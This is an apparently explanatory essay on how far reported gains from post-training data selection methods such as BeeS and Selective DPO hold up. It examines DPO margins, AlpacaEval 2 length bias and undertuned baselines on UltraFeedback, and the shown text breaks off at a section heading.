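# How reliable are the reported gains from post-training data selection methods?

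## What post-training data selection is and what a reported gain consists of

Large language models learn in two broad stages. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. Post-training covers the shorter rounds of training that come afterwards, on much smaller datasets, and these turn a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and answers in the way people prefer. Data selection is the practice of choosing part of a post-training dataset by some score or rule and training on that part alone. (Researchers tend to call it pruning when they care mostly about what they throw away.)

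Training on less data costs less, and it may also produce a better model if some of the discarded examples were harmful. Many papers report both benefits. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained several models on a tenth of UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 60,000 examples. These models scored 3 to 8 points higher on AlpacaEval 2, a widely used benchmark, than the same models trained on the whole dataset. How much such a gain means depends on what else differed between the two training runs and on how the benchmark scores answers.

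### Instruction tuning and preference optimization

Post-training usually starts with instruction tuning, in which people or a stronger model write good answers to a range of prompts and the model trains to reproduce them. Writing good answers is slow, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that judgments of which answer is better are often easier to collect. Preference optimization trains on these judgments in the form of preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. In an invented example, the prompt is "At what temperature does water boil on the summit of Everest?" The chosen response is "About 70 °C, because the air pressure there is only a third of that at sea level." The rejected response is "100 °C. Water always boils at 100 °C."

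The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, needs a reward model, which is a network that gives any response a numerical score. Developers train it to score chosen responses above rejected ones. They then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the best possible solution to the problem "score high but stay close", which ties the reward to the model's own probabilities:

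$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a response, $\pi$ the probability under the trained model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability under the starting model. $Z(x)$ is expensive to estimate, but it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one response from that of another to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of choice, needs only that difference to predict which response people will prefer. Putting the two together gives the DPO loss, the number that training drives down:

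$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)\big], \qquad \Delta_w = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen response, $y_l$ is the rejected response, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pairs. $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are how much training has changed the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Each update raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and pairs that the model still orders wrongly change the model more. The parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model near its starting point.

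### Explicit and implicit margins

Most selection methods for preference data rely on a margin, a measure of how clearly the chosen response beats the rejected one. The explicit margin, which Deng and colleagues call external, comes from a separate reward model. If the reward model scores the two Everest answers at 3.1 and −0.4, the explicit margin is 3.5.

The implicit margin is the change in a model's log-probability for the chosen answer after DPO training, minus the change for the rejected answer. Suppose training raises the chosen answer's log-probability from −42.0 to −40.5 and lowers the rejected answer's from −30.0 to −33.0. The implicit margin is then 1.5 − (−3.0) = 4.5. Deng and colleagues leave out beta, but this doesn't affect a ranking by implicit margin because beta multiplies every pair's margin equally.

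In this example the trained model still gives the rejected answer a higher log-likelihood (−33.0) than the chosen one (−40.5). A positive implicit margin shows only that training raised the likelihood of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, so the rejected answer can still be likelier. This happens often in practice. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) found that in almost half of the UltraFeedback training pairs that a DPO model ordered correctly by implicit reward, the rejected response still had the higher average log-likelihood.

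Beta determines how wide a margin the model needs to reach a given loss. With beta at 0.1, a margin of 4.5 puts 0.45 inside the logistic function, and the loss on the pair falls from 0.69 to 0.49. With beta at 0.01, the same margin lowers the loss only to 0.67, so training has to widen the margin tenfold to reach 0.49. This can degrade the model's output. When Deng and colleagues trained for two epochs (passes over the data) on selected subsets with beta at 0.01, two of their models sometimes produced repeated or chaotic text, and win rates on AlpacaEval 2 fell by more than 10 points. Lowering the learning rate or stopping after one epoch prevented this.

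Deng and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the two kinds of margin on UltraFeedback, although implicit margins from 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter models correlated strongly with each other. The pairs selected as "large-margin" therefore depend heavily on which kind of margin the researcher computed.

### How selection works

The usual pipeline scores every example in the pool, ranks the examples, keeps a fraction, and trains the model on that fraction. Deng and colleagues scored examples by merging explicit and implicit margins into one probability, and they usually kept a tenth of the pool. Other methods differ mainly in the score.

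Some scores estimate quality, such as a judge's rating of an answer or the explicit margin of a pair. Others estimate difficulty. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains models on one half of the pool, computes the DPO loss on each pair in the other half, and calls a pair difficult if its loss is high. Under the formula above, a low loss is equivalent to a large implicit margin, measured by a model that never trained on the pair. Removing difficult pairs is therefore closely related to keeping large-margin pairs.

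Diversity scores are lower for examples that resemble ones already in the subset, so that five hundred near-identical cooking questions do not fill it. Scores for similarity to a target task are higher for examples that should help with one particular skill. Some methods estimate this from gradients, the directions in which each example would change the model's parameters. Uncertainty scores, which come from the older field of active learning, are higher for examples on which a model is uncertain. For preference pairs, that often means a margin near zero, the opposite of what a large-margin method keeps. Deng and colleagues acknowledge the dispute over whether hard pairs help or hinder training.

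### The two benchmarks behind most claims

AlpacaEval 2 consists of 805 prompts. The tested model answers each one, and a judge compares its answer with a stored answer from GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. The judge is also GPT-4 Turbo. It gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the raw win rate is the average of these probabilities over all prompts, as a percentage. A score of 50 means a draw with GPT-4 Turbo.

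LLM judges tend to favor longer answers, and so do people. According to the documentation of *AlpacaEval*, a rule that always picks the longer answer agrees with the majority of human annotators 62.2% of the time, compared with 65.7% for a single human and 69.2% for an earlier GPT-4 judge. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that developers could easily exploit this preference. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked to be detailed.

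Their remedy is a length-controlled win rate. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the identity of the model, the difference in length between the two answers, and the difficulty of the instruction. Then they set the length term to zero and recompute the average to estimate what the win rate would have been with answers of equal length. With this correction, the same prompting trick moved GPT-4 Turbo's win rate only from 41.9 to 51.6. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

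Because that correlation covers 38 models of widely different strength, it is good evidence that AlpacaEval 2 distinguishes strong models from weak ones, but much weaker evidence about a three-point gap between two versions of one small model. The correction also doesn't fully remove the influence of length. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), a single Llama-3-8B model scored from 23 to 29 on the length-controlled measure, depending on the length its instructions asked for. That six-point difference is as large as many of the gains that selection papers report. AlpacaEval's developers advise against relying on it for high-stakes decisions such as model release, and they note that it does not measure the risks a model could cause.

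*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models on prompts that each have a verified better and worse response. A model earns a point when it scores the better response higher, so guessing yields 50%. The core sections are Chat (358 prompts), Chat Hard (456, with trick questions and subtly wrong answers), Safety (740) and Reasoning (1,431, mostly pairs of correct and buggy code). Researchers who select data for training reward models report their gains on RewardBench, and researchers who need a reward model to compute explicit margins often pick one from its leaderboard.

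Lambert and colleagues also tested the implicit rewards of DPO models. Tülu 2 70B scored 97.5% on Chat but only 52.8% on a collection of older preference test sets, where leading purpose-built reward models scored around 75%. Implicit margins can evidently be little better than chance on data unlike the model's training data.

### What a gain is made of

A reported gain is the score of a model trained on selected data minus the score of a baseline model. The baseline may be trained on the whole pool (the full-set baseline) or on a random subset of the same size as the selected data (the random baseline). The selected data are one possible cause of the difference, and there are at least six others.

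The rival's training settings can matter a lot. Deng and colleagues and Meng and colleagues both used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts with the model's own responses, ranked by the reward model PairRM, so we can compare their AlpacaEval 2 scores.

| Training data | Source | Length-controlled | Raw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | Deng and colleagues | 22.9 | 22.6 |
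| Random tenth | Deng and colleagues | 31.5 | 31.9 |
| Selected tenth | Deng and colleagues | 36.4 | 36.5 |
| Full set | Deng and colleagues | 32.3 | 32.4 |
| None (starting model) | Meng and colleagues | 26.0 | 25.3 |
| Full set, tuned settings | Meng and colleagues | 40.3 | 37.9 |

Deng and colleagues fixed beta at 0.1 and trained for two epochs, while Meng and colleagues searched over beta and the learning rate and trained for one. Even the untrained model scored differently in the two papers, perhaps because they sampled its answers at different temperatures (a setting for how random the output is), so it is fairer to compare improvements over each paper's own starting point. Neither group reports this comparison, but subtracting the scores in their tables gives gains of 13.4 points (length-controlled) and 13.9 (raw) for Deng's selected tenth, 14.3 and 12.6 for Meng's tuned training on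 the full set, and only 9.4 and 9.9 for Deng's untuned training on the full set. Tuning the full-data baseline could therefore plausibly account for the whole gain from selection, though the selected subset might have benefited from tuning too. Meng and colleagues warn in general terms that too little tuning may have left earlier work with weak baselines. To their credit, Gao and colleagues searched for the best learning rate for ordinary DPO in their main experiments and then used the same rate on the selected data.

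Training on a subset also changes the number of update steps. At a batch size of 128, two epochs over 60,000 pairs make about 940 updates, and two epochs over 6,000 make about 94. A full-set run can do worse simply because it trained for too long. Comparing against a random subset of equal size controls for this, and often shows how much of the pool was redundant. In the table, a random tenth scored within a point of the full set. The gap can be larger: with the base version of the same model and the original UltraFeedback responses, a random tenth scored 12.3 and the full set 17.3.

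The seed fixes the random choices in a run, so a different seed gives a somewhat different score. Deng and colleagues neither repeated their runs nor reported error bars, saying that such experiments are "typically costly and relatively robust". Some published measurements address how much scores vary by chance and how large a gain must be to exceed that variation.

A reported gain can come from a bias shared by the judge and the method that scored the data. If a reward model and the judge both give higher scores to long, heavily formatted answers, then selecting data with that reward model will raise the judge's scores whether or not the answers improved.

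The choice of subset size is a source of reported gains that is easier to overlook. Gao and colleagues suggest that users can tune the fraction they keep on AlpacaEval 2 itself. For their headline comparison they kept 50% of UltraFeedback, which they chose from earlier curves on the same 805 prompts, though with a reward model as judge. If someone tries several sizes and reports the best one, the score will partly reflect luck, and the full-set baseline doesn't get the same advantage because its size is fixed.

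Finally, a comparison makes a method look better than it is if it leaves out some of the method's computation. Gao and colleagues, for example, train six extra models, each on half the pool, before they train on the selected data.

### Reproduction and replication

Independent tests can separate these explanations, but it matters whether the test is a reproduction or a replication. A reproduction reruns the original code on the original data to check whether the published number comes out again, so it would repeat an undertuned baseline. A replication tests the claim with a new implementation or in a new setting, such as another model or dataset. A failed replication is harder to interpret than a failed reproduction, because the method may not suit the new setting, but a successful one is much better evidence that the selected data caused the gain.

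AlpacaEval 2 results have become difficult to reproduce fully. The judge was gpt-4-1106-preview, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists two shutdown dates for it, March 26 and October 23, 2026, both now past. After a shutdown, the standard interface no longer accepts requests for a model, although OpenAI can sometimes arrange dedicated capacity. Researchers can still retrain the models and compare their answers under a newer judge, but the new win rates will not be comparable with the published ones. Anyone checking a gain therefore has to evaluate both the model trained on selected data and its baseline again.

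## Large-margin selection: a tenth of UltraFeedback against the whole dataset

At NeurIPS 2025, Deng and colleagues reported that training on a selected tenth of UltraFeedback gave higher AlpacaEval 2 scores than training on the full set, for every model they tried. Their method, BeeS, uses a reward model and a small DPO-trained model together to measure how far the chosen response in each pair beats the rejected one, and keeps the pairs with the widest margins. It is hard to tell how much of the lead comes from the selected pairs, because other researchers got much higher scores from training on the full set.

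### Why noisy labels might shrink a model's parameters

The case for large margins starts from the fact that preference labels contain mistakes. Deng and colleagues analyze a simplified model in which the reward is linear, $r(x,y) = \langle \phi(x,y), \omega^* \rangle$. Here $\phi$ is a list of numbers describing a prompt and response, and $\omega^*$ holds the correct weights. Let $m$ be the true margin between the two responses in a pair. Whoever labels the pair prefers the better response with probability $\sigma(m + \zeta)$, where $\zeta$ is a random error. If the errors average out to zero and are small compared with the margin, then

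$$\mathbb{E}_{\zeta}\big[\sigma(m+\zeta)\big] < \sigma(m) \qquad \text{for } m > 0.$$

This follows from the shape of the logistic curve, which flattens as it rises. An error that lowers the margin lowers the probability more than an equal error in the other direction raises it. The labels therefore look less decisive than the true preferences, and weights fitted to them shrink towards zero. If the noise completely overwhelms the margin, the labels are random and the best-fitting weights are zero.

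Suppose, for illustration, that the true margin is 2 and the error adds or subtracts 1.5 with equal probability. Without the error, labelers would pick the better response 88% of the time. With it, they pick that response 97% of the time when the error is positive and 62% when it is negative, an average of 80%. Fitting a model to those labels gives a margin of about 1.4.

Selecting pairs with a large measured margin has the opposite effect. These pairs are less likely to have flipped labels, but their errors are also more likely to have favored the chosen response. In the invented example, keeping only the pairs with positive error gives an inferred margin of 3.5. Deng and colleagues call this parameter inflation and argue that it can offset the shrinkage. The derivation doesn't guarantee that the two cancel, though, and in this example the inflation overshoots the true margin by more than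 the shrinkage undershot it. They also note that if some set of weights orders every kept pair correctly, scaling those weights up keeps reducing the loss, so training needs regularization or early stopping.

Lowering beta is a simpler way to undo the shrinkage. DPO fits beta times the implicit margin to the log-odds in the labels. With beta at 0.1, log-odds of 2 correspond to an implicit margin of 20, and the noisy log-odds of 1.4 correspond to a margin of 14. Setting beta to 0.07 brings the margin back to 20 without discarding any pairs. Real noise won't shrink every margin by the same factor, so lowering beta corrects the shrinkage only imperfectly. Selection also removes pairs with reversed labels, which matters if the labeling errors are systematic. Still, the theory gives a good reason to compare selection with full-set training at several values of beta.

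### How BeeS scores a pair

BeeS needs a reward model and a weakly trained DPO model. For the former, Deng and colleagues used Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, which then led the RewardBench leaderboard at its size. For the latter, they trained Llama-3.2-3B with DPO on 2,000 random pairs from the pool. The method then has three steps:

1. Compute the explicit margin of every pair with the reward model, and the implicit margin with the small DPO model.
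2. Convert both margins to numbers between 0 and 1 and combine them.
3. Keep the pairs with the highest combined score, usually about 6,000 of 60,000, and train the target model on them.

The conversion is linear between a lower bound $a$ and an upper bound $b$. Margins below $a$ get 0 and margins above $b$ get 1:

$$P = \frac{m - a}{b - a} \quad (a \le m \le b), \qquad P_{\text{both}} = \frac{P_{\text{ex}}\,P_{\text{im}}}{P_{\text{ex}}\,P_{\text{im}} + (1-P_{\text{ex}})(1-P_{\text{im}})}$$

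An earlier version of the paper sets $a$ to −2 and $b$ high enough that very few pairs exceed it. The second formula multiplies the odds from the two signals, which follows from Bayes' rule if the two sources err independently and neither answer is favored beforehand. The weak correlation between explicit and implicit margins makes independence fairly plausible. But $P$ is only a rescaled margin, and a value of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of such labels are right, so the result is best read as a ranking score.

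Suppose $a$ is −2 and $b$ is 8 for both signals. The Everest pair, with an explicit margin of 3.5 and an implicit margin of 4.5, gets 0.55 and 0.65, which combine to 0.69. A pair with an explicit margin of 7 and an implicit margin of −2 gets 0.9 and 0, which combine to 0. Adding the margins instead would have given that pair a score of 5.

Using two signals seems to protect against either one failing. In a preliminary comparison, Deng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,000 pairs chosen by various rules from three datasets: TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts), Anthropic's HH (helpful and harmless dialogue) and UltraFeedback. GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with reference answers. For UltraFeedback they used the original AlpacaEval, so these win rates are much higher than those on AlpacaEval 2, whose reference answers come from a newer, stronger model.

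| Dataset | Before DPO | Random | Largest explicit margins | Largest implicit margins | BeeS | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 34.0 | 46.5 | 66.3 | 30.8 | 83.3 | 36.8 |
| HH | 70.3 | 84.3 | 82.3 | 92.3 | 90.3 | 92.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.5 | 82.9 | 91.2 | 89.8 | 91.7 | 81.0 |

Selecting by explicit margin did slightly worse than random selection on HH, and selecting by implicit margin did much worse on TL;DR. BeeS was first or close to first everywhere, though it did not beat the full dataset on HH.

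They also trained on the pairs with the most negative implicit margins. This left the model worse than before DPO on all three datasets (19.8, 32.0 and 37.0), which is strong evidence that the implicit margin can be used to identify harmful pairs. The training loss fell as fast on these pairs as on the large-margin ones. A model evidently learns bad preferences as easily as good ones, so researchers can't tell from a falling loss which kind it is learning.

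### The headline of 3 to 8 points

The main experiments use AlpacaEval 2 and larger models. The table below gives length-controlled win rates first and raw win rates second. The last column shows differences calculated from the published scores before rounding. "Own responses" means the version of UltraFeedback in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote both responses.

| Model and data | Random tenth | BeeS tenth | Full set | BeeS minus full set |
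|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B Base, original responses | 12.3 / 11.0 | 19.5 / 19.1 | 17.3 / 15.3 | 2.2 / 3.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, original responses | 22.7 / 24.6 | 30.0 / 30.5 | 28.6 / 26.5 | 1.4 / 3.9 |
| Llama-3-8B Base, Instruct model's responses | 11.6 / 9.5 | 21.7 / 20.0 | 19.9 / 16.5 | 1.8 / 3.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, own responses | 31.5 / 31.9 | 36.4 / 36.5 | 32.3 / 32.4 | 4.1 / 4.0 |
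| Mistral-7B-Instruct | not reported | 26.0 / 20.5 | 18.0 / 18.8 | 8.0 / 1.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | not reported | 46.2 / 43.8 | 39.7 / 38.2 | 6.5 / 5.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct | not reported | 50.2 / 49.7 | 50.0 / 46.8 | 0.2 / 2.9 |

The headline gain of 3 to 8 points is right only if one takes the larger of the raw and length-controlled win-rate gains in each of the seven settings. The larger gains range from 2.9 to 8.0 points, and the smaller ones from 0.2 to 5.5. Only two settings show a gain above 3 points on both measures. Mistral's length-controlled win rate rose by 8 points, but its raw win rate rose by less than 2. With Qwen-2.5-14B, the length-controlled gain is almost zero.

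Still, all fourteen differences are positive and average about 3.5 points on either measure, which is respectable even for single runs without error bars. A fairer summary than "3 to 8" would be "usually 2 to 6, and occasionally near 0 or 8".

The comparison with random subsets is more convincing, because both sides train on the same number of pairs for the same number of updates. In the four Llama settings, BeeS beat a random tenth by between about 4.5 and 10.5 points, so the choice of pairs matters under these training settings. However, large-margin pairs may simply change the model faster. Deng and colleagues found that the loss fell fastest and the implicit margin grew fastest on the subsets BeeS chose. In a run this short, training on a random subset with a higher learning rate or a lower beta might close part of the gap, but they did not test this.

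Combining the two margins adds less than selecting by margin in the first place. In each Llama setting, BeeS beat the better of the two single-margin rules by 0.2 to 1.3 points in length-controlled win rate and 1.0 to 1.7 points in raw win rate. It also avoids the risk of choosing the worse single rule, since the better one changes with the dataset.

A rival selection rule in the same experiments complicates the large-margin explanation. It keeps pairs whose two responses get nearly equal scores for how much the prompt helps a model predict them, because similar responses are thought to teach more. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct's own responses, this rule scored 35.0 length-controlled and 34.3 raw, which also beats the full set. Studies disagree about small margins, and *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) favors hard pairs. But the full-set run is also suspect,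 because two nearly opposite rules both beat it.

### How good was the full-set baseline?

Deng and colleagues used the same settings for the subsets and the full set: two epochs, a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, and a beta of 0.1 (0.5 for TL;DR). The comparison may still be unfair, because the full-set run makes about ten times as many updates, and settings that suit a short run may be wrong for a long one.

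Label noise alone can't explain why training on the full TL;DR dataset did worse than training on a random sample of it. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 34.0 before DPO, 46.5 after training on 2,000 random pairs, and only 36.8 after training on all 93,000. The random sample should contain about the same proportion of bad labels as the full set, so the cause was probably the length of training or settings that didn't suit it. Random selection would therefore have gained about 10 of the more than 46 points by which BeeS beat the full set on this dataset.

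To separate the effect of selection from that of shorter training, one could save checkpoints at regular intervals during full-set training, choose the best one on prompts outside the benchmark, and compare it with BeeS. If it matched BeeS, the gain would come from shorter training, and if it scored lower, from the selected pairs. Deng and colleagues do not report such a run, but their random baseline approximates one of those checkpoints. Two epochs on a random tenth make as many updates as a full run stopped a tenth of the way through, though the learning-rate schedule differs and pairs are repeated. In three of the four Llama settings, the random tenth scored 5 to 8 points below the full set (length-controlled), so stopping that early would have lowered the score. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct's own responses, the two were within a point, which is compatible with scores that stayed flat for the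 rest of training or peaked somewhere in between.

In this last setting, Meng and colleagues reached 40.3 with tuned DPO on the full dataset, while Deng and colleagues reached 32.3. Both groups used the dataset that Meng and colleagues built by sampling five responses per prompt and pairing the best with the worst according to PairRM, so the difference lies in the training. In preliminary runs, Meng and colleagues tried batch sizes of 32, 64 and 128 and one to three epochs, and settled on a batch size of 128 and a single epoch, or about 470 updates. They then searched over three values of beta (0.01, 0.05 and 0.1) and four learning rates between $3 \times 10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$.

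Evaluation accounts for part of the gap. Meng and colleagues sampled Llama's answers at a temperature of 0.9, while Deng and colleagues used 0.7. The untrained model's scores already differ by 3 points. Meng and colleagues name GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Deng and colleagues say only "GPT-4", but the benchmark's standard judge is GPT-4 Turbo, so a different judge seems unlikely to explain much.

The baseline looks even weaker for Mistral, the model behind the headline 8-point gain. Full-set DPO raised its length-controlled score only from 17.1 to 18.0. With tuned DPO on Mistral's own responses, Meng and colleagues reached 26.8 length-controlled and 24.9 raw, both above BeeS (26.0 and 20.5). This comparison assumes that the two groups used the same pairs, and Deng and colleagues do list the Mistral version of the dataset. The groups' scores for the untrained Mistral also agree to the decimal,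 but this is weak support because they sampled at different temperatures, so at least one group probably took the score from elsewhere, such as the benchmark's public leaderboard. Even so, most of the 8 points seem to come from comparing BeeS with a full-set run that barely improved the model.

The baseline was weaker in some experiments than in others. For Llama-3-8B Base on the original UltraFeedback responses, Deng and colleagues got 17.3 and 15.3 from the full set, close to the tuned 18.2 and 15.5 of Meng and colleagues, and BeeS beat both. However, Deng and colleagues' base model had different instruction tuning and started about 3 points higher on the length-controlled measure. No comparable tuned score is at hand for the Qwen models, so the gain of 5.5 to 6.5 points on Qwen-2.5-7B remains the best BeeS result that no known stronger baseline undercuts.

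Weak baselines are a wider problem in preference optimization. After tuning every method they compared, Meng and colleagues found that many proposed variants of DPO had no advantage over standard DPO. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two well-known alternatives, IPO and KTO, scored 35.6 and 33.1 (length-controlled), while tuned DPO scored 40.3. Both would have looked like improvements if they had left DPO at 32.3.

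### What happened when both sides got a lower beta

Deng and colleagues provide the best answer to this criticism. They repeated the comparison on Llama-3-8B-Instruct's own responses with beta at 0.01. The scores, from a table in an earlier version of the paper, are shown here beside the main results.

| Training data | Beta | Epochs | Length-controlled | Raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 0.1 | 2 | 32.3 | 32.4 |
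| BeeS tenth | 0.1 | 2 | 36.4 | 36.5 |
| Full set | 0.01 | 2 | 38.7 | 39.6 |
| BeeS tenth | 0.01 | 2 | 43.7 | 42.5 |
| Full set | 0.01 | 1 | 40.3 | 37.9 |
| BeeS tenth | 0.01 | 1 | 45.2 | 41.9 |

Lowering beta raised the full-set score by 6.3 points length-controlled and 7.1 raw, which is more than the published gain from BeeS selection at the original beta. Selection still helped after the change, by 5.0 points length-controlled and 2.9 raw over two epochs, so the two improvements largely add up. A tuned baseline can therefore account for the size of the original gain, but it doesn't make selection redundant in this setting.

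The one-epoch comparison gives a similar result (4.9 and 4.0), but its full-set row exactly matches the tuned score of Meng and colleagues, as do the neighboring rows for IPO and KTO. Deng and colleagues apparently took the row from that paper. If so, the subset and full-set scores were obtained at different sampling temperatures. The row still suggests that halving the length of full-set training changes the scores by only a point or two, raising one measure and lowering the other, so early stopping alone is unlikely to close the gap for this model. A more thorough hyperparameter search might narrow it, since 0.01 was the lowest beta either group tried and the best value may well differ between a noisy pool and a cleaner subset.

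In the published version, Deng and colleagues add that, at this beta, training on 3,000 selected pairs, a twentieth of the pool, worked about as well as training on the full set.

They nevertheless advise against such a low beta, and their own runs support this. Their models began to produce chaotic text in runs that trained on 6,000 pairs chosen by a single margin. For Mistral, the log-probability of the chosen responses fell from −400 to −1,400 and that of the rejected responses from −600 to −4,600. This is a success by DPO's objective, because the implicit margin grew to 3,000, but the model had become far less likely to write either response. The theory predicts this. Large-margin pairs are easy to order correctly, so the loss keeps rewarding a wider margin, and a low beta only weakly limits how far the model drifts from the reference model.

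Deng and colleagues also suspect that a low beta harms other skills, such as reasoning. Meng and colleagues' tuned model scored 49.8% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, down from 68.7% before DPO. They suggest several possible causes, including a mismatched prompt format in the test, and they saw similar drops with other training methods. A cautious beta of 0.1 is thus a defensible choice for someone who wants a generally capable model, but it is harder to defend when AlpacaEval 2 is the only measure of success.

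### Choosing pairs or relabeling them

BeeS also uses information that the full-set baseline lacks. PairRM labeled Llama's own responses, but BeeS also selects pairs using Skywork's reward model, which is newer and larger. Part of the gain may therefore come from the better reward model rather than from training on fewer pairs. The results from selecting on one margin at a time are consistent with this. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct's own responses, selecting by explicit margin beat the full set by 2.8 points (length-controlled), while selecting by implicit margin beat it by only 1.4. On the original UltraFeedback responses, which GPT-4 labeled, implicit margins did better than explicit ones.

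Anyone with a strong reward model could instead use it to relabel the whole dataset. Meng and colleagues did this in a later update, ranking the five responses to each prompt with ArmoRM, a stronger reward model than the PairRM they had used before. Full-set DPO's length-controlled win rate rose from 40.3 to 48.2, and its raw win rate rose from 37.9 to 47.5. BeeS never scores as high after a single round of training on the same model, even with the lower beta. The comparison is loose, since the reward models differ and ranking five responses takes more scoring than ranking two. But relabeling is an obvious alternative to selection, and Deng and colleagues did not test it with Skywork's model.

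### Other losses and repeated rounds

If BeeS selects better data, its subset should help other training methods too. Deng and colleagues tested three on Llama-3-8B Base. IPO moves each pair's margin towards a fixed target, KTO learns from single responses marked good or bad, and SLiC stops widening a pair's margin once it is large enough. The BeeS subset beat the full set with all three, by more than 12 points with IPO. With the Instruct model, it did better in most comparisons. The gain is therefore unlikely to be specific to the DPO loss. These results are weaker evidence against poor tuning as the explanation, because a full-set run with IPO or KTO can be just as badly tuned as one with DPO.

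They also tried iterative DPO, in which the model writes new responses in each round, a reward model picks the best and worst for each prompt, and the model trains on the resulting pairs. Ordinary iterative DPO used 20,000 prompts per round, and the BeeS version kept 5,000 of the resulting pairs. After three rounds, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 48.5 length-controlled and 55.0 raw with BeeS, compared with 44.5 and 53.1 without it. (The introduction swaps the two BeeS scores.) The base model gained 3.3 and 3.1 points, although BeeS had been slightly behind after the first round.

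These gains did not come from longer answers, since the BeeS models wrote slightly shorter ones after the third round. A better labeler is also a less likely explanation here, because the labels are fresh and, if the experiment followed the usual procedure, the same reward model ranked the responses on both sides of the comparison. The experiment has no baseline trained on 5,000 random pairs per round, so it cannot separate the benefit of choosing good pairs from that of making a quarter as many updates.

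### Evidence from other groups

No independent group seems to have published a rerun of BeeS, although the code and data are public. Gao and colleagues report gains from a related idea, removing difficult pairs, but their method is different and has its own baselines.

The nearest outside evidence is in *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), which compared preference datasets and also tested a much milder filter. It scored the pairs in several datasets with a separate reward model and dropped those in which the model disagreed with the label. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B models trained on the remaining pairs did better on almost all benchmarks. For UltraFeedback, the reward model agreed with about 75% of the labels, and the dataset's creators had reported only 59–68% agreement with human annotators. GPT-4 had often given both responses in a pair the same score, which leaves little basis for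 calling one better.

These findings support the premise of BeeS that UltraFeedback contains many doubtful labels and that a reward model can find enough of them to matter, but they don't test its more striking claim about training on a tenth of the dataset. Removing only the disputed pairs would keep roughly three quarters of UltraFeedback, while BeeS also discards tens of thousands of pairs whose labels are probably correct.

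## Selective DPO: removing difficult preference pairs

BeeS discards many pairs whose labels are probably right, and its theory gives little reason to expect those pairs to do harm. Gao and colleagues argue that training on pairs that are too hard for a given model makes it worse, even when the labels are correct. Their method, Selective DPO, drops the harder half of UltraFeedback and trains on the rest. They report that it beats ordinary DPO by 9 to 16 points on AlpacaEval 2. The claimed gain is largest for Mistral, but it shrinks by roughly 40% when compared against a better DPO baseline from another paper.

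### How to tell that a pair is difficult

Selective DPO defines a pair's difficulty as how long a model takes to learn it without training on it. Gao and colleagues train the model with DPO on other pairs and check the held-out pair after every update. The pair's learned step is the earliest step after which beta times the implicit margin stays above 0.4 for the rest of the run. At 0.4, the model implicitly gives the chosen response a 60% chance of being preferred.

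The Selective DPO paper measured learned steps for 300 UltraFeedback pairs in 40 runs, with four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters each trained on ten subsets. The models learned the pairs in a similar order from run to run.

Checking a whole dataset after every update would take far too much compute, so Selective DPO uses the validation loss instead. This is the DPO loss on a pair, measured with a finished model that did not train on that pair. A loss above 0.69 means the model orders the pair wrongly. For each of the four models, the rank correlation between a pair's average learned step and its average validation loss was 0.92 or 0.93.

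The 0.93 figure shows that the measure requiring less compute tracks the one requiring more, partly because both come from the same implicit margin. It doesn't measure agreement between separate runs. The evidence for that is a heat map, which does support a stable order of difficulty. But a stable order doesn't show why a pair is hard, since a model would also be slow to learn a mislabeled pair in every run.

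The full method has three steps:

1. Split the pool at random into two halves and train a DPO model on each. Do this three times, which gives six "reference models" (not to be confused with the starting model in the DPO formula).
2. Compute each pair's loss under the three reference models that did not train on it, and average the results.
3. Keep the half of the pool with the lowest average loss, and train the target model on it for one epoch, from the easiest pair to the hardest.

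This ranking resembles the implicit half of BeeS, except that the scores come from six copies of the target model instead of one small model. Training the six copies takes more compute than the final training run. Gao and colleagues also tried scoring with a 3-billion-parameter model and training a 7-billion-parameter one. This helped, but somewhat less than ranking by the larger model's own losses.

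### The four-model experiment

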